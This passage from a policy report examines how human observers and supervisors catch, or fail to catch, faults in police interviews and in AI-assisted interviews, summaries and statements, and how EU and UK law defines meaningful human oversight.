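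Another lawyer stepped in later. The police kept pressing a boy about whether he had assaulted his sister. He first said that he might have caught her during a scuffle, then that he might have hit her but wasn't sure. The lawyer then told him not to guess. The advice may have prevented a firmer admission, but the recording already contained the uncertain one.

Even lawyers who intervene let other faults pass. In four of the interrogations, officers explained the right to silence and then urged the suspect to tell the truth, and the lawyer present did not object. The Nottingham researchers found a similar problem with the caution, which warns suspects that they don't have to speak but that their silence may count against them in court. In their 40 randomly chosen interviews, officers explained the caution misleadingly in nine and not at all in six. No lawyer or appropriate adult stepped in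 to make sure that the child had understood. If observers had an independent one-in-five chance of objecting in each interview, the chance of no objections in all 15 would be under 4%.

But lawyers sometimes stay silent for tactical reasons. One told Kemp and Hodgson that it was sometimes better to "let the police dig themselves into a hole", because a court could later exclude the evidence. The Nottingham researchers give a similar explanation for why lawyers didn't speak up about the caution. If the record suggests that the child didn't understand it, the prosecution will find it harder to use the child's silence against them. A count of missed interventions therefore exaggerates how often lawyers let their clients down.

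The tactic depends on someone raising the fault later. Kemp and Hodgson think often nobody will, because a different lawyer may represent the suspect in court and most defendants eventually plead guilty. A supervisor of an automated interview takes a similar risk if she lets a bad question pass because a reviewer will see the transcript, and she doesn't have the lawyer's excuse that staying silent might help the suspect.

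Complaints about passive lawyers go back decades. *Review of the Role of the Legal Adviser in Police Stations* (Pearse and Gudjonsson, 1996) discussed findings that many legal advisers were passive or compliant, and linked this to PACE's inflexible definition of their role. Many advisers were not qualified lawyers. In 1993 a court acquitted George Heron of murdering a seven-year-old girl after the judge described the police questioning as oppressive. *Ensuring the best service for suspects* (Lantin) reported that a later training kit for legal advisers included a chapter on how to monitor officers' behaviour and when to intervene. The legal academic Hannah Quirk later conducted more than 100 interviews and still described representation at police stations as acquiescent, according to the online magazine The Justice Gap. Lawyers might have been even more passive without the kit, so her description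 doesn't prove that it failed.

### Lawyers who attended by phone or video

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many lawyers advised suspects remotely. The charity Transform Justice and the National Appropriate Adult Network surveyed 315 appropriate adults from organised schemes for *Not Remotely Fair* (2021). Together they had attended more than 4,700 police interviews between September and November 2020, and the lawyer took part remotely in about half of these. Of the 264 who had experience of remote advice and answered a question about its effects, 55% thought it made suspects less able to participate, 33% saw no effect and 1% saw an improvement.

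Some survey respondents described lawyers who weren't paying attention. The Justice Gap's *Calls for end to remote legal advice for vulnerable suspects* (2021) mentions lawyers eating, talking to a gardener, playing Candy Crush and driving around in search of an internet café. These anecdotes don't show how common such behaviour was, and the organisations behind the survey were campaigning to bring lawyers back into police stations. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the Nottingham researchers also saw several lawyers who seemed preoccupied with their phones during interviews.

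Remote lawyers depended on the appropriate adult for things they couldn't see. Some appropriate adults told lawyers who had only an audio connection how the suspect was reacting. They also watched the suspect's body language more closely and reminded the suspect more often that they could stop the interview to get advice. One noticed that lawyers who attended remotely were taking on more clients than they could have managed in person.

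A supervisor of automated interviews is likely to work under similar conditions, following several interviews from another room or city. If the agency has also replaced the human interviewer, there may be nobody in the room to tell the supervisor that the suspect is shaking.

### Adding a second observer

In serious cases, British police may appoint an interview manager, a specialist who advises the senior investigator and the interviewers on how to handle a suspect (*Managing investigative interviews with vulnerable suspects in the UK*, 2024). An interview manager should be well placed to spot a problem that a nervous parent has missed.

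*Supporting a vulnerable suspect through the use of appropriate adults* (2024) compares 25 interviews with an interview manager to 25 without one. All 50 involved vulnerable suspects, and in every one the appropriate adult should have intervened. Appropriate adults missed more opportunities to intervene when there was an interview manager. In all 25 interviews with a manager, whenever the appropriate adult missed a necessary intervention, the manager missed it too.

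If two observers each acted independently on 12% of faults, together they would act on about 23%. Here the second observer added nothing, much as pairs of students in Skitka's flight simulator experiment made as many errors as students working alone.

One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, where each person present leaves it to someone else to act. Appropriate adults may have assumed that a specialist would deal with any serious problem, while the specialist assumed that protecting the suspect was the appropriate adult's job. But police forces probably assign interview managers to the most difficult cases, where there are more opportunities to intervene and so more to miss. Managers also advise the investigation, so they may never have seen protecting the suspect as part of their role. An agency that assigns two supervisors to an automated interview would at least have to decide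 which of them is responsible for stopping it.

### Why observers keep quiet

Many appropriate adults have only a vague idea of what they are supposed to do. In all 12 interrogations Kemp and Hodgson studied, the police told the appropriate adult to help with communication, but they mentioned making sure the interview was fair in only six. In the discussion groups, some appropriate adults saw themselves as neutral referees, others were firmly on the young person's side, and one thought the role included protecting the police.

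Dehaghani and Newman (2019), in *Can – and should – lawyers be considered 'appropriate' appropriate adults?*, blame vague guidance for part of this confusion and point out that fairness is hard to define. The Home Office updated its guidance in December 2024 and added a video in July 2025, according to YJLC's *Home Office Release Video Guide for Appropriate Adults* (2025). The Nottingham researchers acknowledge that the material has improved, but they still found problems with how the police explain the role to parents. One mother didn't know she could speak to her son in private.

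When appropriate adults intervened, they mostly did so in ways the guidance recommends, so confusion about the role can't be the only cause of missed interventions. Farrugia and Gabbert concluded that the adults seemed to know what to do but not when to do it.

Deference to the police is another cause. In *The Appropriate Adult* (2023), an interview study of 14 appropriate adults, participants suggested they might be less likely to carry out their duties if they faced too much conflict with other people in custody. Self-reports from 14 people are limited evidence, but they are more direct evidence than the transcripts of why someone who knows her duty doesn't act on it.

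Some officers openly discourage objections. One told Kemp and Hodgson that when a lawyer tries to block a question, he answers, "It's my interview and I can ask what I want." In one of the recordings, an officer told a parent not to answer questions or talk to their son, and threatened to stop the interview and find another appropriate adult. In one of the Nottingham interviews, a relative tried to intervene and the officer cut them off without finding out what the problem was, and the lawyer didn't object.

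Stepping in can also harm the person it is meant to protect. In another Nottingham interview, a 14-year-old was struggling to breathe and kept coughing. Only his appropriate adult responded, urging everyone to finish so that the boy could see a nurse and get some sleep. Some suspects in the remote-advice survey had questions for their lawyer but did not ask them, to save time. An observer may therefore let a fault pass because objecting would keep a tired child in custody longer.

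None of these studies measured fear of blame. It could well matter more for a supervisor than for a parent, who has no police career to lose. As with the Spanish officers and Kentucky judges, it could make a supervisor either more or less likely to step in.

### Custody officers can refuse but rarely do

Observers might act more often if they had real authority. Custody officers have that authority. When police bring a suspect to the station, a custody officer who isn't part of the investigation must decide whether detention is necessary to secure evidence or to question the person. If it isn't, the suspect should normally go free.

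In records from five police forces for the year to March 2023, custody officers refused detention in 1% of children's cases. The police later took no further action against 61% of the children. These figures don't prove rubber-stamping, because a child can be worth questioning and turn out to be innocent, and arresting officers may bring in only children they have good reason to detain. But the Nottingham researchers argue that custody officers work in organisations where everyone expects detention to follow arrest, and that refusing means challenging colleagues and supervisors.

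Two pilot schemes suggest that custody officers' decisions depend partly on these expectations. In London, custody officers and lawyers received training on how to treat children in custody, and lawyers got involved earlier. Refusals rose and the number of children in detention fell by 30%. Surrey Police cut the initial time limit for holding a child from 24 hours to 12, and the average detention fell from 11 hours 6 minutes to 7 hours 36 minutes. Custody officers welcomed the shorter limit as support for the powers they already had.

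Neither was a randomised trial, and each included several changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered. The London figures could also reflect a fall in arrests. Still, Surrey's custody officers had always been able to release children earlier. The new limit made it normal to ask why a child was still there, so the question probably seemed less like an accusation against the investigating officer.

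The custody officer is the closest counterpart to the supervisor of an automated interrogation, because both work for the agency that wants the result and both have formal power to refuse it. If supervisors behave similarly, a stop button alone won't lead to many stops. An agency might get more stops by requiring supervisors to justify letting an interview continue after a warning, so that they don't have to start an argument to end it.

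### Does it help just to be there?

Observers who say nothing may still do some good. Medford and colleagues concluded that appropriate adults said and did fairly little, but that their presence seemed to have a decisive effect on how the police and lawyers behaved. An officer may ask fewer aggressive questions with a suspect's mother sitting opposite. But suspects with an appropriate adult differ from those without one, and officers might have treated a child or a visibly ill person more gently anyway.

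Later research gives less reason to expect this from lawyers. Clarke, Milne and Bull (2011), in *Interviewing Suspects of Crime*, assessed 174 real interviews from six forces and found no statistical difference in officers' performance between interviews with a legal adviser and interviews without one. They also found that officers trained in PEACE, the interviewing method that police in England and Wales adopted in 1992, conducted longer interviews but otherwise did no better than the rest.

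In forces with a policy of supervising interviews at work, however, officers interviewed better, particularly at the start, when they are supposed to engage the suspect and explain what will happen. The policy also seemed to give some protection to suspects who had no lawyer. Forces chose whether to have the policy, so the better-run ones may have had both the policy and better interviewers. If the policy did help, it may have been because officers knew a superior could assess their work and because they learned from the comments.

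Both effects work through the interviewer, so they may not carry over to software. A detective cares what her sergeant thinks of her, but an automated interviewer has no career to protect, so a silent supervisor probably does nothing to improve its questions. Supervising a human interviewer may have some value even if the supervisor never speaks, but nearly all the value of supervising a machine depends on whether the supervisor intervenes.

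Feedback could work better with software, though. If a supervisor reports that the software keeps asking leading questions, its developers can try to fix the problem for every later interview, while a sergeant has to correct one officer at a time. This works only if supervisors report faults and someone acts on the reports.

### Is it easier to stop a machine?

Stepping in should be easier in some ways when software asks the questions. Appropriate adults fear conflict with the people who work in custody, but software can't take offence, insist that it is in charge or threaten to have the supervisor replaced. The supervisor can pause it without accusing anyone of misconduct. Small corrections should be especially easy. The lawyer in the drugs case needed an officer who was willing to rephrase the question, but a supervisor could have the power to reword it herself.

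But the supervisor may still come into conflict with colleagues. Just as a custody officer who refuses to detain a child has to face the colleague who made the arrest, a supervisor who discards an automated interview may have to explain herself to the detective who needed the statement, and perhaps to the managers who bought the software. She would also be making a more serious claim than someone who objects to a detective's leading question, which may be one person's lapse. A program that asks one suspect a leading question has probably done the same with others, so if the agency admitted the fault, it might have to reopen cases it considers closed.

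An automated interrogation would also have no visible wrongdoer. An observer can hear an officer lose his temper, but software could repeat an accusation ten times in the same polite voice. In Farrugia and Gabbert's transcripts, appropriate adults never challenged improper and leading questions, which would be at least as easy to let pass from a machine the agency had already approved. A supervisor with a clear picture of the suspect could still see distress, which has occasionally led relatives to step in.

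On this evidence, compared with supervising a human interviewer, supervisors of software would probably find it easier to reword a question or call a break, and harder to throw out a finished interview. This is a guess, because all the observers in these studies were watching human interviewers. An experiment could test it by showing supervisors the same faulty interview and telling half of them that a detective asked the questions and the other half that software did. The researchers would have to ask afterwards which faults the supervisors had noticed, to distinguish those who were reluctant to intervene from those who had missed the problem.

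## What happened when officials supervised automated interviews and their records

A few agencies have tried automated interviews supervised by officials, and others have given officials software that summarises or writes up interviews conducted by people. None measured how many faults the officials caught, but two trials of interviewing software at borders come closest to direct evidence on supervised automated interrogation.

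### The AVATAR kiosk at Nogales

In late 2011, US Customs and Border Protection let University of Arizona researchers install an interviewing kiosk called AVATAR at its enrolment centre in Nogales, Arizona, on the Mexican border. People applied there for trusted-traveller status, which lets pre-approved, low-risk travellers use faster lanes. The applicants had already passed background checks, and the last step was an interview of about 20 minutes with an officer. The kiosk interviewed 134 applicants that winter and another 124 in August 2012, according to Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*.

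An animated face followed a branching script of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had ever used illegal drugs. The software could recognise only "yes", "no" and "repeat". It also compared the applicant's voice in each answer with their normal voice and flagged large deviations. An officer could then see the answers on a tablet, colour-coded by how unusual the voice had been, and ask about the flagged ones face to face. Aaron Elkins, who helped develop the kiosk, explained in Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station* that a flag was a reason to probe further, not proof of a lie.

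The kiosk flagged 34% of answers in the first test. In the second it flagged 39%, or about five per applicant, including 16 of 21 answers in one interview. Officers had to tap each flagged answer separately to deal with it. If one answer in 100 was false and the kiosk flagged every false answer, which is a generous assumption, only about one flag in 39 in the second test would have pointed to a false answer.

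Observers' field notes suggest that officers seldom considered the kiosk's flags. The officers had no formal training with the kiosk and did not seem to know how they were supposed to use it. They used the tablet inconsistently, and some did not know that the tablet application existed. One officer thought "voice quality", a term on the tablet, meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. Others interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, so its flags could not guide their questions.

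The kiosk stood in one officer's office, which made things worse because her colleagues were reluctant to bring their applicants in. Every interviewing officer was supposed to use it, but it seemed that only she really did. Scientific American reported that the researchers had hoped for more than 1,000 interviews in the second test but got 124.

Officers who never opened the tablet were neglecting the machine's output rather than deferring to it, because they gave its flags no weight. An auditor who counted only the flags that officers did not follow up might conclude that they were constantly overruling the machine, when many of them had not looked at its output.

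Ignoring the flags may also have been sensible. Nobody had tested whether they were accurate, and the trial was not designed to do so. Applicants took part voluntarily, the results did not decide their applications, and they all still saw an officer. Some officers seemed to regard the kiosk as an academic experiment. They might pay much more attention to a red flag if they could be blamed for approving a smuggler. The evidence also comes from the kiosk's developers, and the field notes describe what observers saw without counting how often it happened.

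Officers were more active during the interviews and often told applicants how to respond. Some of this may have been useful, because the questions confused people. One Mexican applicant asked whether the United States counted as a foreign country, and women who had changed their surname on marriage were unsure whether they had "used other names". But if an officer supplies the answer, the tablet shows a "yes" or "no" that looks like the applicant's own.

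The record was already unreliable. In the first test, the kiosk often recorded "yes" as "no" and the reverse, and it sometimes recorded background noise as an answer. One woman realised she should have answered a question differently but could not go back. An attentive officer could have caught such errors by going over the answers with the applicant, whatever the colours meant.

One interview in the second test was cut short because the kiosk kept asking a woman to repeat herself, nearly a dozen times in all. This is the only documented case of an interview being cut short, and the field notes do not record who ended it. The fault was impossible to overlook, as it was in the four discarded student interviews described earlier.

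Officers' feedback also improved the interviews for later applicants. After the first test, officers went through the script with the researchers, who reworded confusing questions and changed their order. The kiosk also ended an interview as soon as someone gave a disqualifying answer, which was risky because the software confused "yes" with "no". The researchers removed that rule, partly because officers needed the rest of the answers. These corrections came too late for the first 134 applicants.

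### One traveller at the Hungarian border

The EU-funded iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019, gave border guards an explicit judgement about whether travellers were lying. Travellers answered an animated officer's questions in front of a webcam, and software analysed their facial movements for signs of deception. The guard at the crossing received a risk assessment based partly on the result. The project held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

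Jona tried a lie detector for travelers at the Serbian-Hungarian border, as Gallagher and Jona (2019) report in *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the software judged four of her answers false. A Hungarian policeman told her that the system recommended further checks, but nobody carried them out.

Unlike many of the officers at Nogales, this policeman had at least read the result. His inaction spared an honest traveller, but it doesn't show that he recognised the result as wrong. He may have seen no point in searching someone who was trying out an experimental system. We also can't tell from one case how guards would treat travellers whose entry depended on the score. In the lie-detection experiment discussed earlier, people's readiness to follow a prediction varied greatly with whether they had asked for it.

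### Summaries of asylum interviews

Officials have far more experience of reviewing records made by software. In British asylum cases, a person still conducts the interview, but a language model now summarises the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who decides the claim. The evidence from these cases is about reviewing human interviews afterwards, and the person interviewed has much more at stake than at Nogales.

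The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a 2024 pilot in which some decision-makers received AI summaries of interview transcripts. They spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. These figures rely on times the officials logged themselves.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any decision-maker used it. They removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without one. The decision-makers therefore never had a chance to catch those faults themselves.

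This weakens the pilot's more reassuring findings. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without summaries, but the summaries had already passed an expert review. None of the 11 users interviewed felt the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are bad at noticing their own over-reliance, like the programmers who were confident in defective code. The evaluation also reports that 23% of surveyed users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered that survey, so this is about six people.

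The Home Office then gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The summaries come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models might make fewer mistakes.

After the rollout, specialists checked only a small sample of summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, but does not explain what happened to the other 19. The results come from the Home Office's response to a freedom of information request about quality assurance, which the website WhatDoTheyKnow published. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28%.

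Summaries that fail or raise doubts go to a second review, which 30 of 56 failed. If all 56 came from the original 203, about 15% of the sample failed the second review. This lower figure is still above the pilot's 9%, but the specialists applied different tests.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After the rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked by specialists | All | 203, or an estimated 0.3% |
| Failed | 9% | 22% |
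| Reason for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Timing of the check | Before a decision-maker used the summary | After the tool was in general use |
| Source | Home Office | Illingworth; Open Rights Group |

Under the newer test, an accurate summary can fail because it isn't useful, so the 22% could overstate the share that would mislead a decision-maker. It could also understate that share, because specialists score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't fail it. A specialist might still call a summary with a large gap useless.

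The 0.3% is also uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed the number of summaries. Illingworth gets about the same figure by assuming one summary for each of the 17,515 asylum cases the department handles in an average month, or about 70,000 in four months.

Decision-makers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If there really were 70,000 summaries and 22% were bad enough to fail, that would be more than 2,000 failures for every report. With only a tenth as many summaries, there would still be more than 200. Officials may have noticed more mistakes than they reported, because an official who spots one may simply disregard the summary and work from the transcript. That protects the claimant but doesn't help the next one. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how often officials catch faults, but it does show that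 the Home Office can't rely on the inbox to find them.

The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide claims and that AI only helps them navigate interview records and policy information. It added that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, had told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (*Asylum*, 2026).

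If officials read the transcript as carefully as before, the summary can do only limited harm. But the 23 minutes saved came out of their transcript review. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster without skipping anything, and users did describe the summary as a refresher. The pilot doesn't establish how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipping.

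Caseworkers may also read both documents without comparing them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing co-written by an Open Rights Group campaigner, says they do not have to check the summary against the transcript. The pilot version made comparison laborious because it did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the tool simple. Some users said they saved little time because the references were missing. They may have been searching the transcript for the passages behind the summary, which is the best sign in the evaluation that anyone was checking it.

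Claimants could help catch errors in the summary, since they know what they said. Illingworth writes that they may correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary, and that the Home Office does not specifically tell them it has used AI. An official who reads in the summary that a man fled because of debts has no reason to suspect that he also described threats from the police, unless the official finds them in the transcript.

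Outsiders can't yet fill these gaps. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but has not confirmed an inspection. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tools and has obtained a legal opinion that their use is probably unlawful.

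### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

The officers who checked AI-written witness statements in Hertfordshire had a big advantage over asylum decision-makers, because they had conducted the interviews. After each video interview with a domestic abuse victim, the officer corrected the software's draft, and the victim read and signed the statement.

*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) used a log of errors kept by the officers. Some errors were absurd, such as the name of Akhilesh Yadav, an Indian politician, appearing in a transcript. Others could have affected a prosecution. One draft added that a man had a "known history of violence", which nobody had mentioned. Another added a time for a threat. A third added that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view, although she had said nothing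 about either.

Users of the software caught at least some serious fabrications before the statements were final, according to the log. The share they caught is unknown, because the log would not include errors that nobody noticed. One officer was confident that misrepresentations should never survive, since both the officer and the witness read the statement. Both can remember the conversation, but the witness may be exhausted or eager to finish.

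Two statements from one interview differed on what a man did when the victim called 999. In the officer's version, he knocked the phone out of her hand, but in the software's, he took it from her and disconnected the call. Both versions are plausible, so a reader who had not been at the interview would have no reason to question either one. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird ask whether anyone under time pressure would check such a detail.

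Checking the drafts took time. Calls lasted longer when officers used the software, and the paperwork afterwards took 48 minutes more for incidents that led to an investigation. Averaged over all incidents, the expected increase in work was 18.5 minutes. These figures come from few cases, and officers spent some of the time rewriting stilted prose and reordering events. Still, the figures fit the officers' accounts of going through the drafts properly. The Home Office's saving of 23 minutes is harder to reconcile with close checking.

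Hertfordshire's officers also knew the product was unfinished, and finding its errors was part of their job. Developers fixed many of the early faults, though some fixes caused new ones. Officers may check less as the obvious errors disappear. One interviewee who was further removed from the trial warned that it "becomes very easy to stop doing that human check" once people rely on the software.

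Time savings could make this worse. Officers who struggled with writing reported the largest savings, while skilled writers saved less because they corrected more. A police force that judged the software by the time it saved would reward the officers who changed the least. Some of the evaluation's interviewees described a second check later in the process that was not in the official plan. If that check becomes routine, it will use up some of the time saved, and each reader may start to rely on the other to catch errors.

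The witnesses in this pilot were cooperating with the police, and the officers remembered the interviews. A suspect questioned by software would have a strong reason to read the statement closely, but he would be less likely to be believed if he disputed it.

### Job interviews by AI

Employers already let software conduct whole interviews and leave the hiring decision to people. In the largest experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company randomly assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and used it, along with a standardised test, to decide whom to hire.

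Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by people. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The transcripts showed that the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring.

The recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher but relied more on the test when deciding whom to hire, so they evidently didn't just pass the interview result along. They may have trusted the AI's interviews less, or found them so similar that the test better distinguished applicants. Either way, the test gave them evidence that didn't come from the interviewer, which an officer looking at a credibility score often lacks.

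The experiment did not measure whether recruiters would stop a bad interview. Their task was to judge applicants, not the AI's questions, and the researchers did not plant faults for them to find. The better hiring results could have come entirely from better interviews, without any useful corrections by the recruiters. The company could also find out within a month whether its hires had stayed, whereas a detective may wait years to learn whether a statement was reliable, if the case ever reaches a court.

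The US federal government began a similar arrangement in September 2026. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that the first people interviewed would be applicants to the Tech Force, which recruits technology specialists from the private sector for two-year government posts. Virtual agents on the CodeSignal platform interview applicants by phone, audio or text, and hiring managers receive transcribed recordings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US government to use AI virtual agents*.

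The programme had hired about 500 engineers by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). This figure counts hires, not AI interviews, and doesn't show how often managers disagreed with the software or discarded an interview. The programme had also already been running for eight months when the interviews began.

The federal personnel office encourages agencies to combine AI in hiring with human oversight. But it has advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't among the uses that need stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies that follow this advice may have less reason to record what their reviewers do.

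The managers can at least go back to the recordings, which many reviewers of summaries and scores never see. How much this helps depends on which recordings they open. In an early screening round, the most damaging error may be underrating a good applicant, for instance because the software misheard an accent. A manager who listens only to the highest-rated applicants would miss this.

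## What the law asks of a human supervisor

The law could penalize an agency for rubber-stamping, but only if a court or regulator can distinguish it from a real examination. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what a supervisor must be able to do. Compliance with data protection law depends more on what she actually did, and compliance with the rules on interrogation depends on how the authority treated the person it questioned. An agency can therefore comply with one of these and break another.

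### What Article 14 gives the supervisor

The AI Act's main requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule on supervising them, which the EU's 2026 amendments did not change. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The supervisor must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. She must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

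The supervisor must be able to do all of these things, but Article 14 does not require her to open a recording or read a transcript. An inspector could confirm that the software complies without finding out whether anyone had ever used the stop button.

Awareness is also a weak remedy. Teaching students about such errors helped only partly in Skitka's flight simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn of the bias in its manual, but it doesn't decide how many interviews a supervisor must review each day.

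The agency decides that, and according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), an agency that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If "support" includes enough time, a regulator could find a breach by looking at the staff rota. But the Act sets no minimum time per case.

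Article 14 requires people to check a system's output in only one case. An agency may not act on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule. Article 14 requires no such confirmation for credibility scores. A second person might not add much, though, judging by the interview managers who missed the same faults as appropriate adults did.

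### Which interviews the Act covers

*Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses. They include "polygraphs or similar tools" in policing and in migration, asylum and border control, as well as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or helps examine asylum claims. The entries apply only where other law permits the tool's use, so being listed doesn't make a tool lawful.

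The Commission has published examples of what the entries cover, in European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| Software | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Judges a suspect's answers from facial micro-expressions or pupil responses | High-risk |
| Gives a border guard a credibility indicator during an interview | High-risk |
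| Transcribes police interviews and flags changes in tone, without judging truthfulness | Not a polygraph-like tool, but possibly emotion recognition, which is also high-risk |
| Writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Answers general questions on a police website | Not high-risk |

The high-risk rules apply in the second example even though the border guard conducts the interview and makes the decision, so an agency can't avoid them by keeping a person in charge.

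These examples come from the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

The list has no entry for software that only questions people. Police interviewing software that also judged credibility or profiled suspects would be high-risk, but software that only asked questions and stored the answers might not be. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, a chatbot that didn't score anyone led a participant to remember a tattoo. Similar software could alter a witness's memory without being subject to Article 14.

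Software that writes summaries loses its exemption if it introduces "elements not contained in the applicant's statements", as it does when it invents a detail. But the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, and no provider intends its software to invent things. The draft examples don't make clear whether an accidental invention is enough to lose the exemption.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027. Systems introduced before then are covered only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A border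 agency that installs a credibility kiosk in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied, as long as its design didn't change significantly.

The same amendments weakened a general duty on staff training. Organisations that provide or use AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The duty to give supervisors of high-risk systems the necessary training is separate.

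### When a score counts as the decision

EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Border and asylum authorities mostly come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A separate 2016 directive covers police and prohibits such decisions unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

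Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an agency cannot avoid these rules just by having an official click "approve". A decision still counts as solely automated if the official routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. Oversight must be meaningful, and the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

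The Court of Justice of the EU went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the woman would be unable to get an explanation of her score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

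The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. That finding is close to an override rate and, like one, doesn't show whether reviewers were careful. Because the SCHUFA test measures how much the score influences decisions, it may cover careful reviewers as well as careless ones. This matters little to the person being scored, who gains rights against the score either way.

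The SCHUFA ruling could apply to a credibility score from an outside supplier. If border guards search nearly everyone the software marks as deceptive, a court might treat the mark as the decision, provided a search affects the traveller seriously enough. SCHUFA concerned only the GDPR, but courts might well apply the same reasoning to the police directive, which uses similar wording. The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026.

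### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the changes took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

The Act doesn't list what a reviewer has to do. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act and has been under revision. The ICO expects reviewers to actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A regulator could test this by comparing the material a supervisor opened with the material she would have needed to read.

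But the Act also changed what happens if she fails the test. UK police used to be allowed to make a significant decision solely by machine only if a law required or authorised it. They now generally need such a law only if the decision involves sensitive data, such as health or biometric data, and the person has not explicitly consented. In other cases they can automate the decision as long as they inform the person and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. They can skip these safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

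A UK police decision is no longer unlawful just because a human supervisor rubber-stamped it. The police force could still have broken the law, because if it believed its supervisors were examining each case, it probably didn't tell anyone that the decision was automated.

### Rules on the interrogation itself

The UN Convention against Torture applies whether a person or a machine asks the questions. It prohibits torture without exception and requires states to prevent other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. States must keep their interrogation rules, methods and practices under systematic review, and courts may not use a statement obtained by torture except as evidence against someone accused of torture. The Convention doesn't require anyone to read every transcript, but a government that never examined what its automated interviewer said to suspects would struggle to show that it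 had reviewed its methods.

The Méndez Principles of 2021 describe a good interview more specifically. Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, initiated the non-binding principles as an alternative to coercive questioning. They recommend building rapport, training interviewers, attending to interviewees' vulnerabilities and making institutions accountable for how they question people. They were written for human interviewers, but a supervisor could use them to judge software that repeats an accusation until a suspect gives in.

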